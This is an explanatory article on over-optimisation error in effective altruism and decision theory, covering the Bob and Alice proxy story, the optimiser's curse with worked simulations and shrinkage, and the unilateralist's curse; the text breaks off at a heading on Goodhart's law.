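# Over-optimisation error: how trying to maximise impact can produce worse outcomes than aiming less hard

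## What over-optimisation error is

Over-optimisation means searching for the best option, by some given standard, past the point where further search improves the real outcome. The error occurs when this leads to a worse result than a less thorough searcher with the same aims would have got. The subject belongs to epistemology and the theory of practical rationality, and philosophers have long known one version of it, which is that people who pursue happiness tend to miss it. Much of the recent writing comes out of effective altruism, a movement and body of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members compare charities, careers and research topics by how much good each is likely to do, so it matters to them whether searching for the very best one can backfire.

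### Bob and Alice

In 2022 the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt published a deliberately exaggerated story about an assistant called Bob. Alice, a busy executive, is going to be late for a meeting in a nearby city and asks Bob to sort out the journey. When he asks what he should optimise for, she tells him to get her there as fast as possible, thinking of a taxi or a train. Bob works out that a taxi takes about 90 minutes and that the train, with the wait, is slower. A helicopter that lands on the hotel roof would take 65 minutes, and a driver willing to break the speed limit could do the whole trip in 60. If that driver takes Alice to the helipad, the helicopter route takes 57. If Bob pays a landowner to let the helicopter land closer by, or pays security people to clear some land without permission, it takes under 55. By the end he is thinking of clearing the street as a runway for a private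 jet, from which a skydiving instructor will jump with Alice onto the hotel roof.

Bob's arithmetic is correct. The helicopter saves 25 minutes over the taxi, and the later refinements save another five, three and perhaps two, but the cost, the legal risk and the chance of killing Alice all rise. Bob is using journey time as a proxy, a measurable or simplified stand-in for what someone really wants. Alice wants to arrive safely, legally and at a reasonable cost. The proxy works well for choosing between a taxi and a train, because both are affordable, legal and safe, and only the time differs. It fails once Bob considers options that differ in other ways too. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target.

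Cotton-Barratt divides making something as good as possible into two stages. The first is reflecting on what it is for and what counts as good. The second is optimising for that purpose, which means finding the option that serves it best. Only the second stage feels like optimising, and he calls doing too much of it over-optimisation. Bob's only reflection is to ask one question. If he had gone back to Alice, he would have learned that money starts to matter to her somewhere in the thousands of dollars and that she does not want to take legal or physical risks.

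Bob also loses some useful knowledge with each step away from his starting list. Taxis and trains come to mind first because they are common, and they are common because they are usually good ways of getting to another city. The list therefore reflects knowledge that he could not have written down.

Cotton-Barratt suggests spending between 3 and 30 per cent of the time an activity will take on reflection, and offers a toy calculation, reconstructed here. If every doubling of reflection time makes the work 10 per cent better, quality grows as *r* to the power 0.14, where *r* is the share of time spent reflecting. The time left for the work shrinks as 1 − *r*. The product of the two peaks at *r* = 0.14/1.14, or about 12 per cent. That figure is only illustrative, since the 10 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows that modest returns justify a fair amount of thought about the purpose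 of the work.

Optimising hard is sometimes right. A player in the final of a chess competition with a large cash prize knows the purpose, which is to win the game, and all the rules, so they should look for the best move as hard as possible. One of Cotton-Barratt's readers also defended Bob, suggesting that his frantic search might have led him to the idea that Alice could join the start of the meeting by video. It might have, but he would then have moved from asking how Alice could travel fastest to asking how the meeting could go well. That is reflection on the purpose, even if it happens by accident.

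### Where the idea comes from

*Against naive effective altruism*, a talk in Berlin (Caviola, 2017), had already warned that explicitly trying to do the most good can go wrong because human cognition is limited. Caviola was concerned about people who apply the idea without reflection. Cotton-Barratt, another effective altruist, later described how an eager person with an incomplete instruction can go wrong even without any special bias or fanaticism.

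A few months later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the point to effective altruism as a whole in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022). To maximise something is to put everything else aside for it, which he thinks is a terrible idea unless you are really sure you are maximising the right thing. Effective altruists are trying to maximise "good", which they disagree about and cannot reliably define or measure.

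Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, discussed this theme in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He connected it to an older distinction in moral philosophy between the standard we judge actions by and the way we choose them. He also pointed out that effective altruism needs only two ideas from the utilitarian tradition, that helping others matters a great deal and that helping ten people matters ten times as much as helping one. Neither idea requires people to maximise their impact.

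### The moderate optimiser

The story of Bob is persuasive partly because the taxi was clearly better. Real cases are rarely so clear, so it helps to state the claim more precisely.

*Limits of Optimization* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2023) defines optimisation as choosing an *x* from a set *M* such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*m*) for every *m* in *M*. Here *M* is someone's model of the available options and *f* is the objective that ranks them. The real value of the result, by the standards of the person choosing, is a separate quantity, which this report calls *V*. As the search widens, the *f* of the best option found so far can only rise or stay level, but its *V* may rise for a while and then fall. Over-optimisation is search that continues after *V* has started to fall.

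Carissimo and Korecki describe three ways that optimising can fail to produce the best outcome. The model of the world may be wrong, the user may have picked the wrong objective, or the act of optimising may change the system or the user's idea of what is best. They complain that engineers who see an optimisation fail often conclude that they need a more powerful method. A more powerful method makes the outcome worse if the objective was wrong.

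To identify over-optimisation error, we compare a keen optimiser with a moderate one, who has the same aims but searches less, stops at a good option, or relies on habit and common sense. If a keen optimiser gives everything to distant strangers and a moderate person spends the money on a nephew's education, we may prefer one life to the other, but we learn nothing about over-optimisation, because the two people wanted different things.

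To show that the optimiser did worse, one has to judge both results by the aims the two people share, not by the proxy, since Bob will always do better on journey time. One also has to allow for luck by considering expected value, which is the average of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives. Someone who prefers that plan to a certain rescue of five people will save nobody nine times out of ten, and each time the moderate person will have saved five. Yet by the standard of expected value, the gambler chose better. So a single bad outcome, even a disastrous one, is weak evidence of over-optimisation. Better evidence would be a comparison of averages over many choices, or an identifiable defect in the search that one would expect to do damage again.

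Expected value is also what many careful altruists try to maximise, but they work from an estimate of it. The figure at the bottom of a spreadsheet is a proxy for the action's expected value, just as journey time was a proxy for a good journey.

### Criterion and decision procedure

A person can achieve less of a goal by trying harder to reach it. The usual explanation distinguishes a criterion, the standard by which we judge an action, from a decision procedure, the method someone uses to choose it. Consulting the standard for every decision may not be the best way to meet it.

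The oldest illustration is the paradox of hedonism. Dietz's *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* describes it as the idea that a person who intrinsically desires only pleasure may, for that very reason, fail to get it. Ord gave 80,000 Hours an everyday example. Someone gets up wondering what would make them happy today, then which breakfast cereal would make them happiest, then whether it would help to chew more slowly. That person will probably have a worse morning than someone who just eats breakfast. Ord is right to add that this is not really a paradox, since happiness can be the correct standard for a morning and still be a bad thing to think about during it. Dietz traces the problem to what the person wants, whereas Ord traces it to what they keep thinking about. A hedonist who stopped calculating over the cereal could still lack the attachments to friends and work that give other people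 much of their pleasure.

Most of the philosophical literature on the distinction concerns utilitarianism, which says the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. Critics had objected that applying such a theory to real situations always leads to difficulties or paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they were confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Railton (1984), in *Alienation, consequentialism, and the demands of morality*, argued along similar lines that consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, need not be self-defeating. Railton's model is the "sophisticated consequentialist", whom *The Alienation Objection* describes as someone committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist.

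In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gives bias as a practical reason for keeping the two apart. People who weigh up happiness case by case will tend to reach conclusions that favour themselves and people like them. For example, someone may decide that a friend's possession would create more happiness if they owned it themselves, and steal it.

Not everyone is happy with the split between criterion and procedure. The philosopher Brad Hooker notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that the simplest version of the theory uses one formula as both. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, he thinks consequentialists should recommend a procedure dominated by rules, but he sees a problem for those who do so and then deny that rules have any part in what makes an act right. Love of All Wisdom's *The tennis player's paradox* (2010) raises a related worry about a tennis player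 so intent on winning that he plays badly, who takes up the other pleasures of the game in order to win more. The objection is that although he did this for the sake of his old goal, he has still changed his goals, and in practice he has given up the belief that only winning matters.

This point has some merit. Whether the player now cares about something besides winning depends on whether he would keep savouring long rallies even if they made him lose matches. If he would stop, winning is still his standard and only his method has changed. The distinction makes little difference to over-optimisation, because either way he wins more than he did when he thought only about winning.

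### Would a perfect maximiser make this mistake?

A convinced maximiser has a good reply to this. If bad friendships, narrow thinking and skydives onto hotel roofs reduce the good a person does, someone who maximised properly would take that into account and avoid them. If they don't reduce it, the maximiser sees nothing to object to. On this view, Bob maximised badly because he left out price and safety, not because he maximised too much.

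Karnofsky raises this puzzle about his own argument, since he believes the pitfalls he describes would be bad for most goals that someone might plausibly maximise. One of his replies is that the pitfalls are bad regardless of their effect on the goal. He thinks honesty is usually useful, but he also thinks it is good in itself, and an argument for dishonesty would leave him uneasy even if he could find no flaw in it. His other reply is that widely promoting the goal of maximising something can lead people to behave in ways that are bad for that goal. This could happen with effective altruism, which is a set of messages that people want to spread.

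The appeal to honesty is a reason to doubt the aim, but it will not persuade a maximiser who is sure what to maximise and values honesty only as a means to it. The point about spreading a goal is much stronger, since the maximiser need not accept any new value. It also applies to a single person. If someone with limited time, patchy information and ordinary self-interest adopts the policy "always pick the option with the highest estimate", the consequences of adopting it may be poor by that person's own standard.

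"Maximise correctly" is therefore the right criterion, but it is almost no help in deciding what to do. Alice could have correctly told Bob to get her there in whatever way was best, all things considered, but he would have known no more about helicopters than before. Karnofsky grants that one can argue from almost any goal for being trustworthy and keeping options open. He doubts that anyone can make the argument compelling and widely accepted enough to restrain everyone committed to maximising that goal. One of his readers hoped that expected-value calculations would eventually become good enough to follow directly, and another asked how anybody would know when they had.

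When many people try to maximise their impact, the result can be bad even if nobody has miscalculated. *Doing good best isn't the EA ideal* argues that individual maximisation is rarely optimal for groups, because it pushes people towards a narrow range of careers and very few people are ideal for any given job. If a hundred graduates each conclude that the same research post does the most good, most of them will spend years preparing for a job they do not get. People's goals can also conflict. Karnofsky observes that some effective altruists think the long-run future is better the more people it contains, while others think nearly the opposite. The two camps currently look for common ground, but if each pursued its own goal without restraint, they would spend much of their effort undoing each other's work.

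A perfect maximiser would not make an over-optimisation error, but real people can, because they are limited agents and because many of them may pursue the same goal at once.

### What it is not

Over-optimisation makes the choice itself worse, though it is easy to confuse with wasting time. Someone who spends a whole afternoon comparing kettles to get a slightly better one has probably used the afternoon badly, but she does have the better kettle. Bob's plans, by contrast, would get worse even if planning took no time. The two losses often occur together, so anyone comparing a keen optimiser with a moderate one has to judge the quality of their choices separately from the time they spent.

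Over-optimisation error also differs from having bad aims. A swindler who searches harder for the best way to rob pensioners does more harm, but he gets what he wants. Bob, by contrast, wanted what Alice wanted and failed to deliver it. The distinction is less clear when a person sincerely believes that only one thing matters and sacrifices the rest to it. This is over-optimisation if the person would regret the losses when shown them, and a mistaken value if not.

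Naive utilitarianism is more closely related to over-optimisation error. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord defines it as treating the utilitarian standard as a decision procedure, which means calculating how much happiness each option would produce and choosing the one with the most. A naive utilitarian is likely to over-optimise, but Bob and the anxious hedonist at breakfast both over-optimise without any moral theory. Someone can also be a naive utilitarian with hardly any search, for example by deciding to lie after thirty seconds of crude arithmetic.

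The kind of person who is prone to all this is the hardest thing to define. Benjamin Todd, who helped to found 80,000 Hours, tried to do so in a 2023 list of what he had changed his mind about since the fall of FTX. He had become more worried about people with an "aggressive optimizing" style, who are overconfident in a narrow view of their own and ready to act on it ambitiously, even where that breaks important norms. He also called them naive optimisers and said they might be common among, for example, gung-ho utilitarians. Some utilitarian readers protested. One suggested that Todd should watch for psychological traits rather than ethical views, because a reckless person who believed in strict moral rules could cause just as much trouble. Todd replied that he had been trying to do that, and that he was worried about high confidence in utilitarianism combined with a lack of qualms about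 putting it into practice.

Another reader then argued that neither confidence nor a lack of qualms was essential, and that utilitarians are naive when they go against common-sense norms because of fragile personal calculations. On this view, telling a lie for the greater good is naive even when the person has low confidence and plenty of qualms, while a person can decide never to lie with complete confidence and no qualms without being naive. Todd replied that he had not meant naive optimising to be the same thing as naive utilitarianism, but he accepted that confidence might not be the key trait and said he found the exact trait hard to name.

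It seems best to reserve "naive optimising" for acting confidently on one's own narrow calculation, even against widely shared norms, and to treat the narrow calculation as its core and confidence as something that usually accompanies it. Naive optimising is a trait of a person, whereas over-optimisation happens in a particular search, so people without the trait can still make the error. Bob, for example, is unsure enough of himself to ask Alice what he should optimise for, but then takes her answer literally.

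## How picking the highest estimate selects for error

Bob knew how long each journey would take, but people who compare charities have only rough estimates of what each one will achieve. This can mislead them even if they have the right goal and no bias. The option that ranks highest is usually there partly because it is good and partly because someone has overestimated it, so it tends to be worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named this the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives everyday examples, such as a supermarket queue that turns out slower than expected and a second date that is less exciting than the first.

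### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, and her estimates are unbiased, meaning that each may be too high or too low but the errors average zero. If she picked an option at random, its value would on average match her estimate. But she picks the option with the highest estimate, and an option is more likely to be picked this way if its estimate is much too high.

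In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all truly worth zero, and the error in each estimate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Picking the highest estimate therefore means picking the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. The chooser expects a value of 0.85 on average but gets zero. This expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Each extra option increases the disappointment by less than the one before.

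The result does not depend on normal errors or on identical options. Write *f* for an option's estimate and *V* for its true value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best:

*f*(chosen) − *V*(chosen) ≥ *f*(chosen) − *V*(best) ≥ *f*(best) − *V*(best)

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The quantity on the right averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment, on the left, must average zero or more.

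Expected disappointment is largest when the options are identical. If they differ, the best one is more likely to be picked, and the disappointment is smaller. When the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and when they are worth −2, 0 and 2, it is 0.21. The 2006 paper gave these figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The curse therefore fades much more slowly than the original figures suggested. The paper's figure of 0.85 for identical options was right.

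Shared errors also make the curse milder. Two plans for developing an oil field may rest on the same guess about how much oil is there, so a mistake in that guess raises or lowers the estimated value of both. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the chosen option looks too good on average. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. We should therefore expect less disappointment when choosing between two malaria charities whose estimates use the same death rates than when choosing between a malaria charity and a research institute.

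### Disappointment and harm

She did not choose badly, since the three options were identical. In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the result, not bad decision-making. He and two colleagues studied a similar problem in 2007, in which someone will face one of several situations and choose between two uncertain options. If they plan to take the better-looking option in each situation and average the estimates for those options, they will overrate the plan. Averaging over more situations does not help, because the estimates for the chosen options tend to be too high in every situation.

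Picking the highest estimate can lead to serious disappointment without doing harm. With the options worth −1, 0 and 1, someone who picks this way finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. Her choice has an average estimate of about 1.22 and an average true value of about 0.68, which is still far better than the zero she would average by picking at random.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measure the harm as regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Regret averages about 0.32 in this example. It depends only on which option the person picks, so a better estimate of the winner's value reduces regret only if it changes that choice. In their simulations of online experiments, uncorrected estimates produced the lowest regret.

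When the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the person should expect less from it than its estimate suggests. This can matter a good deal when she decides how much money to commit, or whether the option is worth its cost.

### When more search gives a worse result

Estimates often differ in how noisy they are. Berman and colleagues describe an experimenter with a well-tested default who tries out new versions, most of which will make no difference. The estimates for the new versions are rougher than the estimate for the default. A simplified case shows how a search like this can do real damage.

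Suppose someone is choosing between a safe option that is certain to be worth 1 and *n* speculative options that are all truly worth 0. Her estimates of the speculative options are unbiased, with independent standard normal errors, and she picks the option with the highest estimate. She picks the safe option only if every speculative estimate falls below 1, and each does so with probability 0.84. Because the speculative options are worth nothing, the average value of her choice is 0.84 to the power *n*.

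| Speculative options examined | Average estimate of the chosen option | Average true value of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 0.18 |

As she searches more, the estimated value of her choice rises while its actual value falls. A moderate optimiser who stops at the safe option gets 1. Nobody in the example is biased or has the wrong goal.

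One of Muehlhauser's readers offered a version with gold coins. There are ten boxes, and the label on each gives the number of coins inside plus a random error. The first label is 50, with no error. The other nine range from 36 to 60, with errors of up to 19 coins either way. These nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so picking the one marked 60 yields five fewer coins than picking the first. A precise estimate can even make an option less likely to be picked. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers ten bidders for an item that is worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

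Stricter selection can backfire in a similar way when people or firms must survive several rounds of it. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) model performance as skill plus noise and show that the survivors' average skill can rise at first and then fall.

Gelman's point about good decisions still holds if an "estimate" is a person's best judgement given everything she knows. The raw numbers here are not estimates in that sense. If she knows that untested ideas seldom work, the ranking doesn't include that information.

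The example is also deliberately extreme, because every speculative option in it is worthless. If their true values instead varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a few would be really good. Someone who examined ten and picked the one with the highest estimate would then get about 1.13 on average, which beats the safe option. Searching among uncertain options is most dangerous when their true values differ little and their estimates differ a lot.

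### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, which is what the person would have expected before doing the analysis. This is shrinkage. In the simplest case the revised estimate is

α*f* + (1 − α)*m*, where α = 1/(1 + (σ_error/σ_true)²)

Here *m* is the prior expectation, σ_error is the typical size of the errors and σ_true is the spread of true values among options of that kind. If the errors are small compared with that spread, α is close to 1 and the estimate hardly changes, but if they are large, the estimate moves most of the way to *m*.

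If the prior is right, the option with the highest revised estimate will, on average, be as good as that estimate. This is because each revised estimate is the average true value of options that received a similar original estimate, so it already allows for luck. One of Muehlhauser's readers objected that revising the estimates only produces a new batch with the same problem. That would be true if the revised estimates were just more careful versions of the originals, with no allowance for luck.

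In the safe-versus-speculative example, someone who knew that speculative options never work would set α to 0 and always take the safe one. Someone less well informed might think the speculative options' true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. She would then halve every speculative estimate, so an option would need an estimate above 2 to beat the safe one. With ten speculative options, her choice would be worth 0.79 on average even though her prior is too generous, compared with 0.18 if she used the raw estimates. If she were right about the spread, her choice would be worth about 1.21 with halved estimates and 1.13 with raw ones.

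The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), tested the remedy on 30 simulated charities. The number of lives each charity saved per million dollars was drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, and the evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the estimate for the top-ranked charity was typically about 50 lives, or 25 per cent, too high. This is close to the average overestimate given by Arbuzov's formula, which multiplies the standard deviation of the errors by the square root of the share of the estimates' variance that comes from error, and then by the average maximum of *N* standard normal draws, where *N* is the number of charities. Here that gives 50 × √0.2 × 2.04, or about 46 lives. The top-ranked charity was actually the best in a narrow majority of runs.

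titotal then made half the charities speculative. They were no better or worse on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate now meant picking a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives as always backing the best-looking of them. The arithmetic shows why. The top speculative charity has an average estimate of about 388 lives and truly saves about 78, while the top well-evidenced one has an average estimate of about 194 and truly saves about 155.

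For these charities, the formula gives a weight of 0.8 to the well-evidenced group and 0.2 to the speculative one, so a speculative charity needs four times the score of a well-evidenced one to rank equally. With these weights, the evaluator picked a well-evidenced charity 90 per cent of the time, chose correctly between the two groups 75 per cent of the time, and saved more lives than with any of the other strategies.

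Certainty is not valuable in itself. As titotal notes, one can be extremely certain that buying oneself an Xbox will save no lives. The weight an estimate deserves also depends on how noisy it is relative to how much the true results vary. If one kind of charity has estimates twice as noisy as another's, but its true results also vary twice as much, the estimates for both deserve the same weight.

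The effect can be very large when estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* models how people rank threats to humanity and finds that the top threat's probability is overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000. The post describes this figure as highly uncertain, and it depends on the assumed size of the errors, so it is weak evidence about any actual risk. But it does show that a ranking can mean very little when the errors are much larger than the differences between the threats.

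### Where the prior comes from

In a simulation, the programmer sets the spread of true values and the spread of errors, but real evaluators have to guess both. titotal points out that they only see estimates, which mix real differences with errors. Evaluators could separate the two by comparing many past predictions with accurate measurements of the outcomes, but such measurements mostly exist where the uncertainty was already small. They must also guess how correlated the errors are, whether extreme values are more common than a normal distribution implies, and how many overestimates later checks have already removed.

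Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong-way reductions* (2019) argues that these difficulties are fatal in most of the cases effective altruists care about. Its author was a research analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly in charge of the main cost-effectiveness analyses. A wrong-way reduction is an attempt to solve a messy problem with a tidy formula that creates more trouble than it removes. The author accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on both its past estimates and its measured results. But nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most philanthropic programmes, and many causes are new. Without such data, the author thinks careful scepticism, hunches and further enquiry will lead to better choices than an explicit calculation with an invented prior.

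The critic's main example was deworming in places where most people have only light infections with few obvious symptoms. The case for it extrapolates from a study in a very different place, where infections were heavier and involved additional kinds of worm. GiveWell applied many discounts when extrapolating, but the critic doubted that anyone could do this reliably.

In the forum discussion of the post, one reader replied that the mathematics of the correction is sound, and that people who disagree about a prior are disagreeing about an input to it. He added that the curse affects every method of choosing. Someone who ranks charities by gut feeling will also tend to pick the ones she has overrated. Counting how many different models favour an option, which is close to one of the critic's own suggestions, has the same problem, except that the count is overestimated instead of the value.

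Another reader constructed a case in which shrinkage does worse than chance, illustrated here with our own numbers. Suppose one coin is known to land heads 70 per cent of the time, and a hundred others are fair. Someone wants to pick the coin that will land heads most often. She doesn't know the others are fair, and starts by treating every possible bias for each of them as equally likely. She then flips each of them four times. Under her prior, a coin that lands heads all four times should land heads 5/6 of the time in future, so she prefers it to the 70 per cent coin. At least one of the hundred fair coins will almost certainly do this, so she picks the right coin only about once in 635 attempts, whereas choosing at random would succeed once in 101. The guarantee against disappointment therefore holds only relative to the person's own prior, and may fail if that prior doesn't match the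 world.

The first reader answered that her prior was a bad one, since most coins are fair. That is true, but it concedes most of the critic's point, because nobody has comparable experience of novel causes. Using the raw estimates also relies on a prior, however. It sets α at 1, which is right only if the true values are vastly more spread out than the errors, and that is usually implausible for speculative projects.

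The size of the discount matters, though. In the safe-versus-speculative example, someone who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 3 will barely shrink the estimates, and with ten speculative options she gets only 0.24. Someone who thinks it is 0.5 will demand a score of 5, and would pass over an option truly worth 3 about 98 per cent of the time. A rough discount on the noisier options therefore seems better than none, but when a discounted option and a safe one score about the same, it is more useful to collect evidence than to choose between them on their scores.

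A GiveWell staff member said that the optimiser's curse seemed a real threat, but that GiveWell had looked for an explicit adjustment and found nothing promising. Instead, it had commissioned an independent review of the deworming evidence, talked to sceptical researchers and funded studies that might prove it wrong. GiveWell also discounts some weak evidence directly. According to titotal, it multiplies the main estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal doubts that this is enough, because GiveWell still seems to assess each programme separately, without adjusting for having selected the programmes with the highest estimates. Some readers of *The best cause will disappoint you* disagreed about whether weighing several independent perspectives would be better than correcting one long calculation.

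### Models that pass the usual checks

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that more data and better statistics may not solve the problem. They study cases where analysts fit a model to past records, use it to find better decisions, and then use a model again to predict how much those decisions will achieve. They found 55 papers from the past decade in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, and 53 of the 55 estimated the improvement this way.

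Bastani and colleagues prove that the predicted benefit can be large and entirely false even when the model predicts new cases accurately, the past decisions were random, the model is flexible enough to capture the truth, and the analysts used separate data for choosing and for evaluating. Papers that defended the method usually cited at least one of these conditions.

A model can be accurate across past cases and still be wrong about rare ones, and optimising may make those rare cases common. Analysts often stop a flexible model from overfitting by using regularisation, a form of shrinkage that pulls estimates towards zero where data are thin. Suppose few older refugees have gone to a certain city, and those who did rarely found work. Regularisation shrinks the city's estimated disadvantage towards zero, which is the wrong value here, so the city looks acceptable and an algorithm starts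 sending more older refugees there. Checking the plan against a model built from the other half of the records will not help, because that half has equally few such cases and analysts have regularised that model too.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions where no method could do better than random assignment. The usual way of evaluating an assignment still showed employment gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for real refugee populations range from 22 to 75 per cent. The real gains may still be above zero. After Bastani and colleagues privately shared their criticism, one of the research teams established gains by a method that does not depend on a model. Such methods look at past cases where the random assignment happened to match the algorithm's recommendation, and record what happened to those people.

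### The most optimistic person decides

The same thing can happen when many people assess a single option and any one of them can act on it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The paper also gives the real example of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have brought them there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

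In the model, *N* people each want to go ahead with an initiative only if it would do good. Each estimates its value independently, with standard normal errors. If its true value is −1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it positive. The chance that at least one of them will go ahead is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is about half for four people and 82 per cent for ten. The calculation is the same as in the safe-versus-speculative example, with each person in place of one speculative option. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased. A larger group has a more accurate average estimate, but whether anyone acts depends on the highest estimate, which becomes less accurate as the group grows. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a good initiative, as with a veto at the United Nations Security Council.

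Each person can correct for this without talking to the others by asking what the initiative is likely to be worth if she is the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best threshold when true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Each person should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four.

Since few people can make this calculation for a real decision, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They might share their evidence, take a majority vote, or defer to an existing law or institution. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the tendency to act too often, though that person could still be wrong. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research until they could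 discuss its dangers together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference the following year, where they agreed on guidelines.

An obvious objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote, including people outside the government, might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that people used to defer to authority so much that the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. This last reply seems the most convincing, but it makes the principle depend on the setting.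 More conformity would do harm among people who already defer too much. The case for conformity is much stronger in modern science, which rewards originality, and probably in any group whose members pride themselves on acting on their own calculations.

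## How a goal that leaves something out fails at the extreme

Someone whose estimates are all accurate can still over-optimise if the quantity she is trying to maximise leaves out something she cares about. This was Bob's problem with the helicopter. The damage tends to come late, because many of the early ways of pursuing such a goal also improve other things, or at least leave them alone.

### The last few per cent

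Ord explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview. Suppose someone works through all the ways of improving a measure, starting with those that improve it most for the effort. The last options add very little to the measure, but some of them wreck things it does not cover.

Ord's example is someone who takes up running. At first her times improve, she gets fitter and she enjoys having a new project. If she eventually comes to care only about her times, she may run as fast as she ever could but lose her relationships and career. Ord thinks government targets for hospital waiting times go wrong in the same way. A target works pretty well at first, but eventually staff can meet it only by rushing patients through and giving them worse care.

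In a toy model, let *x* be the effort someone puts into the measure, from 0 to 1. The measured gain is 2*x* − *x*², which rises quickly and then levels off. The damage to everything unmeasured is *x*¹⁰, which is tiny at first and then rises steeply as *x* nears 1.

| Effort | Measured gain | Unmeasured damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
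| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The total peaks at about 0.88, when effort is 0.72. Any effort above about 0.86 gives a lower total than stopping at half effort. The last tenth of effort adds 0.01 to the measured gain and 0.65 to the damage.

These curves are invented, and the result depends on them. If the damage were a tenth as large, full effort would give a total of 0.90, well above the total for half effort. In this model, full effort is worse than half effort only if it does more than about 0.25 of damage. But the best level of effort is below the maximum however small the damage is. The measured gain is flat at its peak, so the last small increase in effort adds almost nothing, and any harm still growing at that point outweighs it.

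Sorting the options explains why the last ones add little, but it doesn't explain why they do harm. If side effects had nothing to do with an option's place on the list, the last options would be as likely to help as to hurt. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people leave until last the options they are most reluctant to take, such as giving up a job to take heroin all day for the sake of happiness. Time is also limited, so while a runner's first extra hours of training may replace television, later ones have to come out of sleep or family life.

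The argument also holds only if the last gains are small. Ord imagines a choice between saving one life, 99 lives and 100 lives. Avoiding the first option matters most, and a modest harm elsewhere could cancel the gain from saving 100 lives instead of 99. Charities often differ by much more than this. Ord had studied data on 108 ways of improving health in poor countries, where the median one bought a year of healthy life for about $300. Some were ten times as effective as that, and a few were a hundred times as effective. Someone who settles for a programme a tenth as good as the best one gives up 90 per cent of the benefit. So the argument applies much more to how hard people push themselves or a single plan than to how carefully they compare charities.

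A goal may also leave out a value the person is unsure about. Ord thinks nobody knows which moral theory is right, so someone who believes only happiness matters should still give some weight to freedom or achievement. Even a person with no such doubts usually works alongside people who care about other things, and the last bit of maximising is likely to harm their interests.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

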